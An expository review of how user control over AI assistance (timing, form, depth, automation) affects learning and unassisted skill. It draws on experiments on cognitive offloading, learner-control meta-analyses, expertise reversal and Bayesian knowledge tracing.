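# How Much Control Users Should Have over AI Assistance, and What It Does to Their Own Judgment

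## What control over AI help means and how its effects are measured

User control over AI assistance is a user's ability to decide when an AI system helps, what form the help takes and how much the system explains. Assistants built on large language models can return a complete essay or program as easily as a hint, so how much of the thinking the user does depends partly on what the user asks for and partly on what the assistant's designers allow. Psychologists, education researchers and computer scientists study how these choices affect the work and people's ability to do it later without AI.

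If the designers of an AI assistant allow it, users can control the timing of its help, the form of that help, the depth of explanation and the level of automation. For example, a junior programmer whose program crashes whenever a customer's name contains an accent can ask for a hint about where to look, an explanation of how computers store text, or the corrected code. She can ask at once, after twenty minutes of trying, or not at all.

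Users can control when AI help arrives in more than one way. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) describes an experiment with sliding-block puzzles in which some people pressed a button when they wanted help, while others set an idle time in advance and received help once they had been inactive for that long. The button gives on-demand help, which comes only when the user asks. Help is system-regulated when the system decides both its timing and its form. The timer is between the two, because the user sets the rule and the system applies it.

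Form is the kind of help a user receives. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) describes a school experiment in which one group of students named the physics topic or problem they were struggling with and picked the kind of help they wanted: a hint, an explanation of a concept or more practice problems. Another group named only the topic or problem, and an algorithm picked the kind of help.

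Depth of explanation is how much reasoning the assistant gives with its help, from a one-line reason to a full account of why the old code failed. Level of automation is how much of the job the assistant does itself. It may show the programmer a correction to type in, edit the file once she approves, or find the fault, repair it and run the tests before she looks. She can end up with the same corrected code at any of these levels.

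In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) distinguishes choosing the help from doing the reasoning. A learner who makes every decision about the help can still let the AI do the reasoning, and a system that makes all those decisions can still leave the reasoning to the learner. The interface doesn't determine who does the reasoning either, since people can click through hints passively or check a finished answer line by line.

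### Outcomes that can move apart

The programmer's employer may care most about assisted performance, which is how well she does while the help is available. Unassisted performance is how well she does once the help is gone, and retention is how much of that ability remains after days or weeks. Researchers also measure motivation, or willingness to work at the task, and how accurately people judge their own skill.

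A hypothetical example shows how a group can perform better with AI help but worse without it. Twenty junior programmers get ten bugs to fix in each of three rounds. Half of them have an AI assistant in the second round only.

| Average repairs out of ten | Round 1, no assistant | Round 2 | Round 3, no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant in round 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Never an assistant | 4 | 6 | 7 |

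Programmers who use the assistant make three more repairs than the others in the second round. In the third round, working alone, they make two fewer, which a study that measured only the second round would miss. If they expected to make eight repairs alone because the second round had gone so well, they also overestimated themselves by three.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports an experiment with a game scored in discs. People with an AI assistant did better while they had it. Once it was gone, they led people who had never had it by only 0.25 discs a game, too little to distinguish from no difference. They still rated their success in the unassisted round higher than the comparison group rated its own. Players who scored better with the assistant tended to score worse without it, with a moderate correlation of about −0.31 across 97 people.

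In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had participants work out the order of six objects from five clues, before, during and after a phase in which most of them could spend points to have a simulated AI reveal one object's position. The researchers then predicted each person's final speed from their speed in the middle phase. The prediction was too high by 0.22 correct objects a minute for people who had used the AI, against an actual average of 3.42, and too low by 0.15 for those who had not. A teacher or manager who judged people by their assisted work would make the same kind of error.

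The pattern in the table is not a general rule. Fan's review of the experiments found effects on unassisted ability ranging from clearly negative to clearly positive.

Motivation can also rise without skill rising. Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008) pooled experiments on choice and found that having a choice raised intrinsic motivation (interest in a task for its own sake), effort, task performance and sense of competence. A user who feels more competent after choosing the help may be right, but researchers can find out only by testing the user without the help.

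Cognitive offloading, the use of something outside the head, such as a note or a calculator, to reduce mental effort, helps to explain why people can do good work with assistance yet learn little from it. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had students copy arrangements of twelve pictures on a tablet that never showed the original and the copy at once. Half of the students had to wait two seconds each time they looked back at the original. They looked back less and did worse at the copying, but remembered the arrangements better in a surprise test. In a later experiment, people who had to offload as much as possible but knew that a test was coming made up almost all of the memory loss. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* points out that generative AI lets people offload reasoning and evaluation as well as memory and calculation.

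Desirable difficulties are conditions that slow practice but improve later recall. For instance, people who study paintings by several artists in mixed order learn the artists' styles better than people who study one artist at a time, although most expect the opposite. A user who chooses help based on how smoothly the work goes may therefore choose the help that teaches least. But difficulty helps only if the learner can use it. Fan cites a semester-long trial in which novices who received only prompts to reflect often did not revise their work in response.

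### Comparing groups, with and without the help

A difference between people who use AI help and people who do not may reflect who chooses to use it rather than what the help does. Among Wu and colleagues' participants, those who had asked for help finished at 3.42 correct objects a minute and those who had not at 3.86, but people who find puzzles hard may be the ones who ask.

A randomized comparison deals with this by assigning people to groups by chance, so that the groups are alike on average before the help begins. Wu and colleagues randomized whether help was available and what it cost. Between the first and last phases, people without the AI sped up by 1.95 correct objects a minute, people with expensive help by 1.66 and people with cheap help by 1.32. We would expect this order if easy help held back learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and none passed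 only a lenient statistical test. In the final phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but people took about 112 seconds a puzzle after cheap help and 92 after none.

Self-selection remains a problem with on-demand help even when access is assigned at random, because some people with access never ask for help. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) addresses this with two analyses. The first compares everyone who had the option of AI feedback with everyone who did not, which measures the effect of offering it. The second compares people who received the feedback with statistically matched people from the comparison group.

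To measure unassisted performance, researchers take the help away and give everyone the same test. The removal can itself disturb people, so a poor score might only reflect the surprise of a changed screen. One experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) guarded against this. In it, 349 people solved fraction problems with an AI assistant in a sidebar, then lost it for the last three problems. The 318 people in the comparison group had a sidebar showing worked solutions they had already seen, and it disappeared at the same point. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) randomizes AI help in cancer diagnosis twice, once for the training and once for the cases that follow. The resulting four groups let researchers separate the AI's immediate effect on a diagnosis from what people learn by training with it.

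Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed or kept?*, randomly assigned adults to write an essay in one of three ways. One group adopted an AI's text with minimal change, another had to submit a position and an outline before the AI panel opened, and a third wrote without AI. Everyone then wrote a second essay alone. On this second essay, the adopters' reasoning scored 0.38 points lower than that of the group without AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, while the group that outlined first did not score lower than the group without AI. Of the 328 people assigned to write without AI, 69 showed signs of having used it, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The result held when they included all 900 participants and estimated the missing scores.

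Whether 0.38 points is a lot depends on how widely people's scores vary. An effect size expresses a difference between two groups in standard deviations, the usual measure of that spread:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. The 0.38-point gap is equivalent to d = −0.28, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average adopter reasoned about as well as a person at the 39th percentile of the group without AI. Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers found a much larger deficit, with an effect size of 0.738. Effect sizes let readers compare results from essays and code, but they don't show differences in the tests or the people. The same raw gap also gives a larger d when scores within the group vary less.

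Liu and colleagues decline to call their result a lasting loss of skill because the second essay followed the first by only 15 to 20 minutes. A delayed test would help show whether the effect lasts. Such tests matter most where desirable difficulties are at work, since easy practice can produce good results on the day that fade sooner. The few delayed results on AI are mixed. Fan cites one trial in which people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later, and another in which access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations and most of the gain remained after a week.

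### Separating the choice from the help

Randomization and a delayed test don't isolate the effect of choosing, because choosing also changes the help people receive, and the test measures both effects together. Suppose one group of programmers asks for help when they want it, another gets it on the system's schedule, and the first group learns more. Having a say may have made them try harder, or they may have received fewer finished answers and received them later.

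In a yoked design, researchers pair each person who chooses their own help with a partner who receives the same help. If Ana asks for a hint in her fourth minute and the corrected code in her twentieth, Ben gets a hint in his fourth minute and the code in his twentieth, whether he wants them or not. The amount, form and timing of the help are therefore the same for both. If the researchers assign these roles at random, a difference in later skill over many pairs must come from having chosen.

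Carvalho, Braithwaite and colleagues (2016), in *An In Vivo Study of Self-Regulated Study Sequencing in Introductory Psychology Courses*, used the method in a real course with 2,061 students. Some chose whether their next practice problem would be on the mean, the median or the mode. Others worked through sequences that earlier students had chosen. Both groups averaged 84% on the exam questions, about ten days after practising. Students who practised the same concept several times in a row did slightly better on the exam if they had chosen the sequence themselves, but not if it had been assigned to them. This contrast accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in scores.

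Research on movement skills has used yoking far more, but the effects it reports may be too large. McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature*, pooled experiments that tested people at least a day after practice. Choosers outperformed their yoked partners by g = 0.44, but the estimate fell to 0.107 after the researchers corrected for the tendency of journals and authors to report successes. A newer yoked experiment, *Effect of Self-Controlled Feedback on Motor Learning*, also found an advantage for choosers, but one positive result is little reason to doubt such a large correction.

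Even a clean yoked result has more than one possible explanation. *Self-selection of feedback* points out that the yoked partner gets feedback at moments that suited someone else, and misses it when it would have taught something. Ana's advantage over Ben could come from the satisfaction of deciding or from getting help that matched what confused her. Some motor-learning researchers try to isolate the motivational effect by offering choices that cannot improve the practice, such as the colour of the golf balls.

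A designer who only wants to know whether to offer a choice can use a simpler comparison. *Self-controlled practice and nudging during structural learning of a novel control interface* argues for comparing people who choose with people on the default schedule, and for adding a yoked group only if the choosers do better and someone needs to know why.

The AI experiments of Wu, Liu and their colleagues vary the price of help or the order of work, and neither gives one person the help that another chose. They provide evidence about the effects of different kinds of access, but not about the effect of choosing itself. Yoking would be awkward with a conversational assistant, because its reply to Ana depends on what she typed and may make no sense beside Ben's code. Researchers could copy the timing and form of her requests and let the assistant fit the content to Ben's work, but the match would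 be less exact.

### Losing a skill and never forming it

In the invented table, the programmers who had the assistant improved from four repairs to five, but they failed to form a skill that the others formed in the same time. Medical writers have begun to call this never-skilling or, in Natali's (2025) term, upskilling inhibition. Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had, as when a senior programmer who could repair nine faults before adopting an assistant can repair only seven alone a year later. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds mis-skilling, in which people absorb an AI's errors as if they were knowledge.

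A person can risk both deskilling and never-skilling at once, as when a senior programmer with existing skills to lose starts learning an unfamiliar language. Researchers can detect deskilling by comparing people's performance with their own earlier performance, but to detect never-skilling they have to compare people who learned with the AI to others who learned without it or with a different kind of help.

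Field evidence for either deskilling or never-skilling is scarce. The best-known case of possible deskilling involves experienced doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI, they found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats this as a contested first signal because the study was observational. *AI as Teammate* (2026) finds no direct evidence of never-skilling among medical trainees, but suggests it could go unnoticed because an assessment that assumes earlier competence and looks for decline will not detect that a trainee never learned a skill.

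## What earlier research found when learners controlled their own instruction

In education research, learner control means that learners set the pace, order, content or support of their instruction, while program control means that the software sets them. Researchers have compared the two since the 1970s, usually by giving two groups different versions of the same computer lesson and testing everyone at the end. The lessons were simple by current standards, often screens of text or a video followed by questions.

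Supporters of learner control argued that learners know their own needs better than a course designer can. A trainee who already understands half of a course can skip that half and spend the time on the rest, and someone who finds a page hard can stay on it longer. Learners who choose the order of the material can look up each fact when they need it and connect it to what they already understand. These benefits depend on learners judging correctly what they do and do not know, as Landers and Reddock (2016) point out in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Objective Learner Control in Web-based Instruction*.

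Supporters of learner control also argued that choice motivates people. According to self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed, people need autonomy, competence and connection to others, and they put more effort into activities they feel they have chosen than into ones they feel pressured to do. In *Guiding Learners through Technology-Based Instruction*, Kanar and Bell (2013) cite experiments in which students were more motivated and learned more when instructions used phrases like "you may" instead of "you have to". But they also note that Patall and colleagues found that choice raises interest and effort, but found no reliable effect on later measures of learning.

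In 1975, the instructional designer David Merrill expected learner control to hurt at first and help later, once learners had worked out how to use it. Researchers have barely tested this. Among the studies that Landers and Reddock pooled, those that reported training time averaged 2.8 hours, and three quarters used a single session or less.

### Averages close to zero

*Learner-Control Effects* (Niemiec, Sikorski and Walberg, 1996) pooled 24 studies of computer-assisted instruction and found a small negative average effect of learner control, which implies that the typical student would do slightly better without it. Some earlier reviews had concluded that learner control works less well for younger and less able students. The breakdown by age that Landers and Reddock quote from this meta-analysis does not fit that conclusion: the effect was d = 0.07 in elementary school, 0.28 in high school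 (from only four studies) and −0.23 in college.

Karich, Burns and Maki (2014), in *Updated Meta-Analysis of Learner Control Within Educational Technology*, updated earlier work because educational software had improved so much. Across 29 effects from 18 studies, the average effect of learner control was g = 0.05, which would move a learner from the 50th percentile to the 52nd if scores follow a bell curve. According to Clearing House Unterricht's *Ist Lernsoftware wirklich effektiver, wenn SchülerInnen den Lernprozess selbst in die Hand* (2017), a German review written for teachers, the studies covered 3,618 learners, and the effects were −0.03 in mathematics, 0.00 in science and −0.08 in computing. The effect was larger in history and social studies, at 0.42, but that figure came from only two studies. For software that combined teaching, practice and review of several skills, the effect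 was 0.46.

Karich and colleagues also found larger effects on behaviour, such as time spent on the task, than on academic results, though both were small. *Review Casts Doubt on Importance of Learner Control in Computerized Instruction* (Kurtz, 2014) reports their conclusion that learner control can "likely be ruled out" as the reason educational technology helps.

The results for adults in training are only a little better. Kurt Kraiger and Elizabeth Jerden pooled 30 studies in 2007 and found an average effect of d = 0.19 in favour of learner control. Landers and Reddock later assembled 62 independent samples and separated knowledge, which researchers mostly measured with multiple-choice tests, from skill, which trainees had to demonstrate. Learner control had an average effect of −0.03 on knowledge and 0.18 on skill. Its effect on how much people liked the training was 0.01, which does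 not support the argument that choice motivates learners. Most of the adults were students in laboratories. In the four samples of people who were not students, 178 people in all, participants did 0.22 standard deviations worse with learner control.

The data suggest that the average effect is near zero because learner control helps in some lessons and harms in others, not because it hardly matters who decides. Landers and Reddock estimate that, after allowing for small samples and imprecise tests, 80% of the true effects on knowledge lie between a loss of 0.51 standard deviations and a gain of 0.43.

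Some of the effects near zero may arise because most learners follow the default path through a lesson even when they are free to leave it. If they do, both groups receive almost the same lesson, which leaves little difference for a test to detect.

### Different kinds of control under one name

Karich and colleagues counted a program as learner-controlled if learners decided at least one thing about it, such as the pace, the order or the number of exercises. Landers and Reddock argue that this mixes decisions with little in common, and they distinguish nine kinds of control. Six concern the instruction itself: skipping standard material, opening supplementary material, choosing the sequence, setting the pace, deciding whether to do practice exercises and quizzes, and deciding whether to follow guidance after seeing a result. The other three concern the time of training, its place, and its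 style, such as the look of an on-screen character.

Landers and Reddock could not estimate an effect for four of the nine kinds of control. The comparison group could almost always set its own pace too, both groups always had the same freedom over time and place, and only one study varied style. For each of the other five kinds, Landers and Reddock compared studies in which learners had that kind of control with studies in which learners had other kinds but not that one. The table gives the average effect in each set of studies, measured against program control.

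| What learners could decide | Knowledge, with this control | Knowledge, without it | Skill, with this control | Skill, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping standard material | 0.14 | −0.10 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Opening extra material | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| The sequence | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Whether to practise | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Whether to follow guidance | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.23 |

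People who could skip parts of the training had the best results, learning more on both measures, although they liked the training slightly less. Control over the sequence made little difference to either outcome, as in Carvalho and colleagues' psychology course. The skill figures for practice and guidance deserve little weight because they come from one and three studies, respectively.

Landers and Reddock found that learners who could drop exercises that the comparison group had to do scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on knowledge, while those who could add exercises gained almost nothing (0.01). They had expected control over practice to do harm, since recalling material strengthens memory and people who avoid exercises also miss the feedback. Perhaps people dropped the practice they did not need and used the time better. But each figure comes from only four samples, and the estimated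 range for dropping exercises runs from −0.44 to 1.02, so the same freedom probably does real damage in some courses. Kanar and Bell describe a study by Kenneth Brown in which employees on an online course commonly skipped important practice, and some used less than half of the time available.

The knowledge figure for guidance, 0.05, averages positive and negative results. In two small studies, learners with control were 0.51 ahead of a comparison group that received no feedback, probably because of the feedback. In two others, learners who could decline the feedback were 0.48 behind. In the other nine studies, learners who received feedback and then chose how to respond to it were 0.17 ahead.

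Even the better figures don't isolate the effect of controlling a single decision, because researchers in 97% of the studies gave learners at least two kinds of control at once. Nobody had tested skipping without at least two other kinds, so the advantage in the table is for combinations of controls that included skipping.

The results also depend on the quality of the program that learner control is compared with. Stiller, Petzold and Zinnbauer (2011), in *Presentation time concerning system-paced multimedia instructions and the superiority of learner pacing*, note that learners who set their own pace had done better than those paced by the system in several experiments, but that the system in those experiments had shown the material very fast. In 1985, Robert Tennyson and colleagues compared learners' own pacing with a computer that adjusted the time for them, and the learners who set their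 own pace learned and remembered less.

### Learners who misjudge what they know

The option to skip material should help learners who can tell which parts they have mastered, but beginners have trouble telling. Clearing House Unterricht describes an experiment by Theodore Kopcha and Howard Sullivan with fifth and sixth graders who were practising adding and subtracting positive and negative whole numbers. One version of the software let pupils skip examples and exercises, and the other did not. Pupils who already knew more were better at judging which version would suit them, while those who knew little learned most when they could not skip anything. The pattern resembles expertise reversal, in which support that helps beginners hinders people who already know the subject.

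Pridemore and Klein (1991), in *Control of Feedback in Computer-Assisted Instruction*, recorded such choices one question at a time. They randomly assigned 100 trainee teachers to four versions of a lesson on how to judge whether a test is reliable and valid, and analysed the results of 93. Everyone read 25 screens of text interspersed with 40 multiple-choice questions. Two versions always gave feedback after each answer, while the other two first asked whether the student wanted to check the answer. In each pair, one version showed only whether the answer was right or wrong, and the other also showed the correct answer and a short explanation.

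Having the choice made little difference to scores on the final test, which used the same 40 questions in a new order. Students who always received feedback averaged 28.6 and those who chose averaged 27.7, a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance. The content of the feedback mattered much more. Students who could get explanations averaged 31.2, while those who could get only a verdict averaged 25.1. Since the test repeated the practice questions, often within the same class period, part of that advantage may come from remembering particular answers.

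The students' choices went wrong in a consistent direction. They checked their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong:

| Feedback on offer | Checked after a right answer | Checked after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 83% | 52% |
| Verdict, with the option of an explanation | 96% | 83% |

On average, students got 62% of the practice questions right, so a typical student made about 15 mistakes. In the verdict-only version, a typical student didn't ask for feedback on about seven of these mistakes, even though that was where feedback could have helped most. When students answered a question wrongly and asked for feedback, they got it right on the final test 66% of the time in the explanation version and 28% of the time in the verdict-only version.

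The students probably did not know they were wrong. But Pridemore and Klein did not ask how confident they were, and some may have guessed at questions they found boring or too hard and then moved on. In either case, a program that helps only when asked will often give no help when it would be useful.

People also misjudge when they have learned enough. Kozlowski and DeShon (2005), in *Enhancing Learning, Performance, and Adaptability for Complex Tasks*, cite experiments by Tennyson in which learners who controlled their instruction tended to end it too early and so learned less. They add that much of this research used fairly simple tasks, and they expect the problem to be worse in complex ones.

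### Control together with advice

If learners choose badly because they lack information about their own progress, a program can supply that information and still leave the choice to them. Bradford Bell and Steve Kozlowski tested this idea, which they called adaptive guidance, in 2002. Their trainees learned to run a radar simulation and decided for themselves what to study and practise. After each round, the program used their results to show them their progress and suggest what to work on next, starting with basic operations and moving to strategy later. Compared with trainees who had the same freedom but no guidance, the guided trainees studied in a more sensible order, felt more capable early on, when errors are common, performed better, and transferred their skills better.

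Kanar and Bell later varied only the wording of the guidance. They randomly assigned 130 students to receive suggestions ("you may want to study"), commands ("you must study") or no guidance, and trained them on the same kind of simulation for nine rounds. The students had to identify contacts on a radar screen and stop hostile ones from crossing two boundaries, one of which they could see only by zooming out. All three groups had the same freedom, because the program did not enforce the commands.

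The commands worked best for strategy, which included watching the hidden boundary and dealing with the most urgent contacts first. At the start of training, strategic scores rose by 0.44 standard deviations a round with commands, 0.32 with suggestions and 0.26 with no guidance. The difference between suggestions and no guidance was too small to distinguish from chance. The score counted actions such as zooming out, so students may have gained partly by doing what they had just been told to study.

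This is mixed evidence for self-determination theory. As the theory predicts, commands lowered motivation. Students who received commands averaged 2.73 on a five-point scale of how far they practised out of interest, compared with 3.28 for students without guidance. Yet the students who received commands improved faster. Students who arrived highly motivated learned basic operations faster with suggestions, while those who arrived with little motivation learned them faster with commands. The training lasted three hours, and Kanar and Bell did not measure whether people would have dropped out of a longer course. Lower interest could do more harm when people are free to leave.

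A program can also prompt learners to judge their own progress by asking whether they understand the material or are concentrating on the right part. Sitzmann, Bell and colleagues (2009), in *A multilevel analysis of the effect of prompting self-regulation in technology-delivered instruction*, found that such prompts improved performance over time, both in online training for work and in the laboratory. People with higher ability or more self-confidence gained most. Sitzmann and Ely (2010), in *Sometimes You Need a Reminder*, found that people who received prompts throughout a course learned more and were less likely to drop out.

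In schools, the weakest students seem to gain most from advice that adapts to their work. In *Automated, Adaptive Guidance for K-12 Education*, Gerard, Matuk and colleagues pooled 24 comparisons of automated guidance with ordinary teacher-led instruction. Students did better with automated guidance, particularly those who knew little beforehand. The guidance worked best when students produced something of their own, such as an essay or a diagram of concepts, and less well when they picked from a list of options.

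### What chatbots change

Landers and Reddock found that more recent studies tended to show larger benefits from learner control, with a correlation between year and effect of 0.32 for knowledge and 0.48 for skill. Karich and colleagues looked for the same improvement in studies published up to 2012, but found an average effect barely different from that of 1996. It is therefore unclear whether better software has increased the benefits and whether chatbots might increase them further. Chatbots also give users a kind of control that the older experiments did not include.

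A student using a general-purpose chatbot can ask for a finished answer to almost any exercise before trying it. Landers and Reddock's nine kinds of control do not include this. Their learners could skip an exercise, but they could not have the software do it for them. In Pridemore and Klein's lesson, students saw the correct answer only after giving their own.

The encouraging result on skipping instruction is a poor guide to chatbot use. Skipping can help learners because they pass over what they already know and spend the time on what they don't. Someone using a chatbot can just as easily have it do the work she can't do herself. A teacher can also see when a pupil has skipped an exercise, but a pupil who has a chatbot do it hands in a correct answer.

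The older lessons also had a default path designed to teach the subject, so people who ignored their options still saw most of the material. An open chat window has no such path, so a user who makes no particular effort to learn gets whatever the assistant returns to the first request, which may be the complete solution.

People's tendency to misjudge their own knowledge probably carries over to AI assistance, since it comes from the learner and not the software. Adaptive guidance is harder to transfer. Bell and Kozlowski's program based its advice on trainees' scores from each round of practice. A chatbot that writes a programmer's code for her has no attempt of hers to assess, so it has no evidence of whether she could have written the code herself.

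## Matching help to skill, and who reduces it as skill grows

Help that suits a beginner may hold her back once she knows the subject, an effect called expertise reversal. This is a reason to reduce help as skill grows. Learners can ask for less, or software can reduce it for them. Either way, the decision may rest on a wrong estimate of what the learner can do.

### Why an example that helps a beginner can hinder an expert

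The usual explanation starts with working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. It has room for only a few unfamiliar items, and only briefly. Long-term memory has no such limit, and people organise what they store there into schemas, patterns that join many details into one unit. A chess player who recognises a common opening can treat it as one thing instead of remembering where every piece stands. Schemas also guide action, because someone who recognises a type of problem usually knows what to do next. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) argues that instruction can stand in for the schemas a beginner lacks.

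Suppose a beginner has to write an equation for a circuit in which a lamp lights if current can pass through switch A and at least one of switches B and C. The answer is A × (B + C), where multiplying means "and" and adding means "or". She has to remember what the symbols mean, work out which switches are side by side, try an operation and check whether it brought her closer to the answer. This search can fill her working memory, so that she reaches the answer without noticing the rule behind it. A worked example gives her the steps: B and C are side by side, so add them, and A is in line with the pair, so multiply by A. She can then concentrate on why each step follows, which is how she starts to form a schema.

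An experienced electrician sees how a circuit is arranged and writes the equation at once. If she has to read the example's steps anyway, she must also match them to her own. That teaches her nothing new and takes attention she could have given to a harder circuit.

Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001), in *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples*, tested this with apprentices in mechanical trades. In each of two experiments, 24 trainees either studied worked examples or solved problems themselves. After everyone had gone through the same intensive training, the researchers repeated the comparison with more complex material. In the first experiment, on writing programs for relay circuits, the trainees who studied examples were initially 0.90 standard deviations ahead of those who solved problems, and rated the work as less mentally demanding. After the training, their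 lead shrank to 0.23 standard deviations.

Trainees in the second experiment wrote equations like the one above and already knew a little about the topic. Those who studied examples were 0.26 behind at first, a gap too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.75 behind after more training. The advantage of studying examples shrank in the first experiment and the disadvantage grew in the second, but neither experiment showed a full reversal. Kalyuga's review found such partial reversals more often than full ones. A full reversal appeared among trainees who studied electrical wiring diagrams. At first, explanations printed on the diagram raised their scores on a test of operation and troubleshooting by 1.67 standard deviations, compared with the diagram alone. After training, the same explanations lowered their scores by 0.44.

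Working memory may not be the whole explanation, because motivation could produce the same results. *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain article for teachers, uses self-determination theory to argue that support makes a beginner feel more competent but can make someone who knows the subject feel less free. In 1996, Danielle McNamara and colleagues found that well-informed readers benefited more from a science text that left out some of the explanations. They suggested another possible reason, that the gaps made these readers engage more actively with the text.

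Ratings of mental effort fit the working-memory explanation better than McNamara's. In several experiments that Kalyuga reviews, experienced learners rated the version without explanations as less demanding. If that version worked by making them think harder, they should have found it more demanding. The ratings do not rule out boredom, since people may also rate a tedious lesson as demanding. Kalyuga accepts that overload can reduce motivation and so make the effect stronger.

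How much user control protects experts depends on which explanation is right. If help harms experts because they have to process something they don't need, or because they feel pushed, letting them dismiss it should remove most of the harm. If they benefit from the effort of filling gaps themselves, they lose that benefit whenever they accept help, even help they asked for.

### What matching could be worth

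*A cornerstone of adaptivity* (Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, 2025) pooled 176 effects from 60 studies with 5,924 participants. Learning and the Brain reports that learners with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support (d = 0.505), while learners with more knowledge learned less with high support (d = −0.428). The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities than in other subjects. Few of the studies were in primary schools.

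Kalyuga uses "expert" for anyone who can do a particular class of tasks fluently, so even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. In one experiment on coordinate geometry, the experts were the high-school students who scored in the top half of their group on a pretest. The results of this research therefore apply to students partway through a course, and are weak evidence about surgeons or programmers with twenty years of practice, who may ignore unnecessary help more easily or may be harmed more by it.

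Dividing people into two groups also hides how those with the least knowledge respond to help. Kalyuga describes a 2003 study by Tina Seufert in which students received help connecting a scientific text to its pictures. Students with a moderate amount of knowledge understood the material better with the help. Those who knew least could not use it, because they lacked the basic concepts it relied on. The pooled averages also don't give a designer a score at which to withdraw support. The size of the reversal can depend on what the test measures. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) reports a reversal for applying knowledge to new problems but not for remembering it.

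With these limits in mind, the two averages allow a rough calculation of what matching help to skill might be worth. It is only an illustration. Suppose half the users of a program are beginners and half are advanced students, that "help" means high support and "no help" means low support, and that each group responds exactly as the averages suggest. The gain over giving nobody help is then:

average gain = ½ × (share of beginners who get help × 0.505) − ½ × (share of advanced students who get help × 0.428)

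| Who gets help | Beginners with help | Advanced students with help | Average gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 0.04 |
| Only those who need it | 100% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Users choose, mostly well | 90% | 20% | 0.18 |
| Users choose, regardless of skill | 60% | 60% | 0.02 |
| A program sorts users, with 80% accuracy | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |

Giving everyone help is barely better than giving it to no one, because advanced students lose almost as much as beginners gain. In the two rows where users choose, they have the same freedom, but the average gain is 0.18 in one and 0.02 in the other. The value of control depends on how closely users' choices match their needs, which may be one reason older research found average effects of learner control near zero.

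In this example, free choice leaves users worse off than no help at all if beginners take the help less than about 85% as often as advanced students do. That could happen in practice. In Pridemore and Klein's experiment, trainee teachers checked their correct answers more often than their wrong ones.

The same arithmetic applies to software that decides for its users. A program that places 80% of each group correctly does slightly worse than users who choose well and much better than users who choose without regard to skill. Whether to hand the decision to a program therefore depends partly on how accurately it can estimate skill.

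### How software estimates skill

A popular method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s for tutoring programs. It treats a skill as something a student either has or lacks, and keeps a running estimate of the probability that she has it. The method also needs a slip rate, the chance that a student who has the skill answers wrongly, and a guess rate, the chance that a student who lacks it answers correctly. After a correct answer, the program updates its estimate like this:

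P(skill | correct) = P(skill) × (1 − slip) / [P(skill) × (1 − slip) + (1 − P(skill)) × guess]

Suppose the estimate starts at 0.30, with a slip rate of 0.10 and a guess rate of 0.20. Out of 100 such students, 30 have the skill, and 27 of them answer correctly. Of the 70 who lack it, 14 answer correctly. Of these 41 correct answers, 27 come from students who have the skill, so a correct answer raises the estimate to 27/41, or 0.66. A wrong answer lowers it to 0.05.

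The program then raises its estimate, because the student may have learned the skill by working on the problem. If the chance of that is 10%, the estimate rises from 0.66 to 0.69. With these numbers, three correct answers in a row take the estimate above 0.95, and a program might reasonably stop helping her at that point.

Now suppose an assistant gives such strong hints that 90% of students without the skill also answer correctly. Out of 100 students, 27 with the skill and 63 without it would get the answer right. The estimated probability that a student who answers correctly has the skill is then 27/90, or 0.30, the same as before the student answered. Students with and without the skill are equally likely to succeed, so a correct answer is no evidence of skill.

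A program that doesn't account for the help would keep the guess rate at 0.20, count three copied answers as mastery, and withdraw support from a student who has learned nothing. Correcting the guess rate only partly solves the problem, because the learning step still adds credit for every problem, using the same learning rate whether the student or the assistant does the reasoning. After ten assisted answers, the estimate would reach 0.76 without any evidence that the student could solve a problem alone.

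Another way to estimate skill is to test people briefly without help. In the method Kalyuga describes, a program shows a problem for a short time and asks only for the first step towards the solution. A student fluent in algebra writes a line close to the answer, while a beginner writes the first small operation or nothing useful. The results correlated with those of conventional tests at up to 0.92, and the testing took as little as a fifth of the time.

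Kalyuga and John Sweller used these quick tests to run algebra lessons for high-school students. In the adaptive group, students who passed a test moved on to a stage with fewer worked steps, and those who failed repeated the stage. Comparison students either did the same tasks as a partner in the adaptive group or worked through the entire set. The adaptive group gained more knowledge, by 0.46 standard deviations in one study and 0.55 in another. Since some comparison students did the same tasks as their partners, the advantage probably came in part from matching help to each student's skill.

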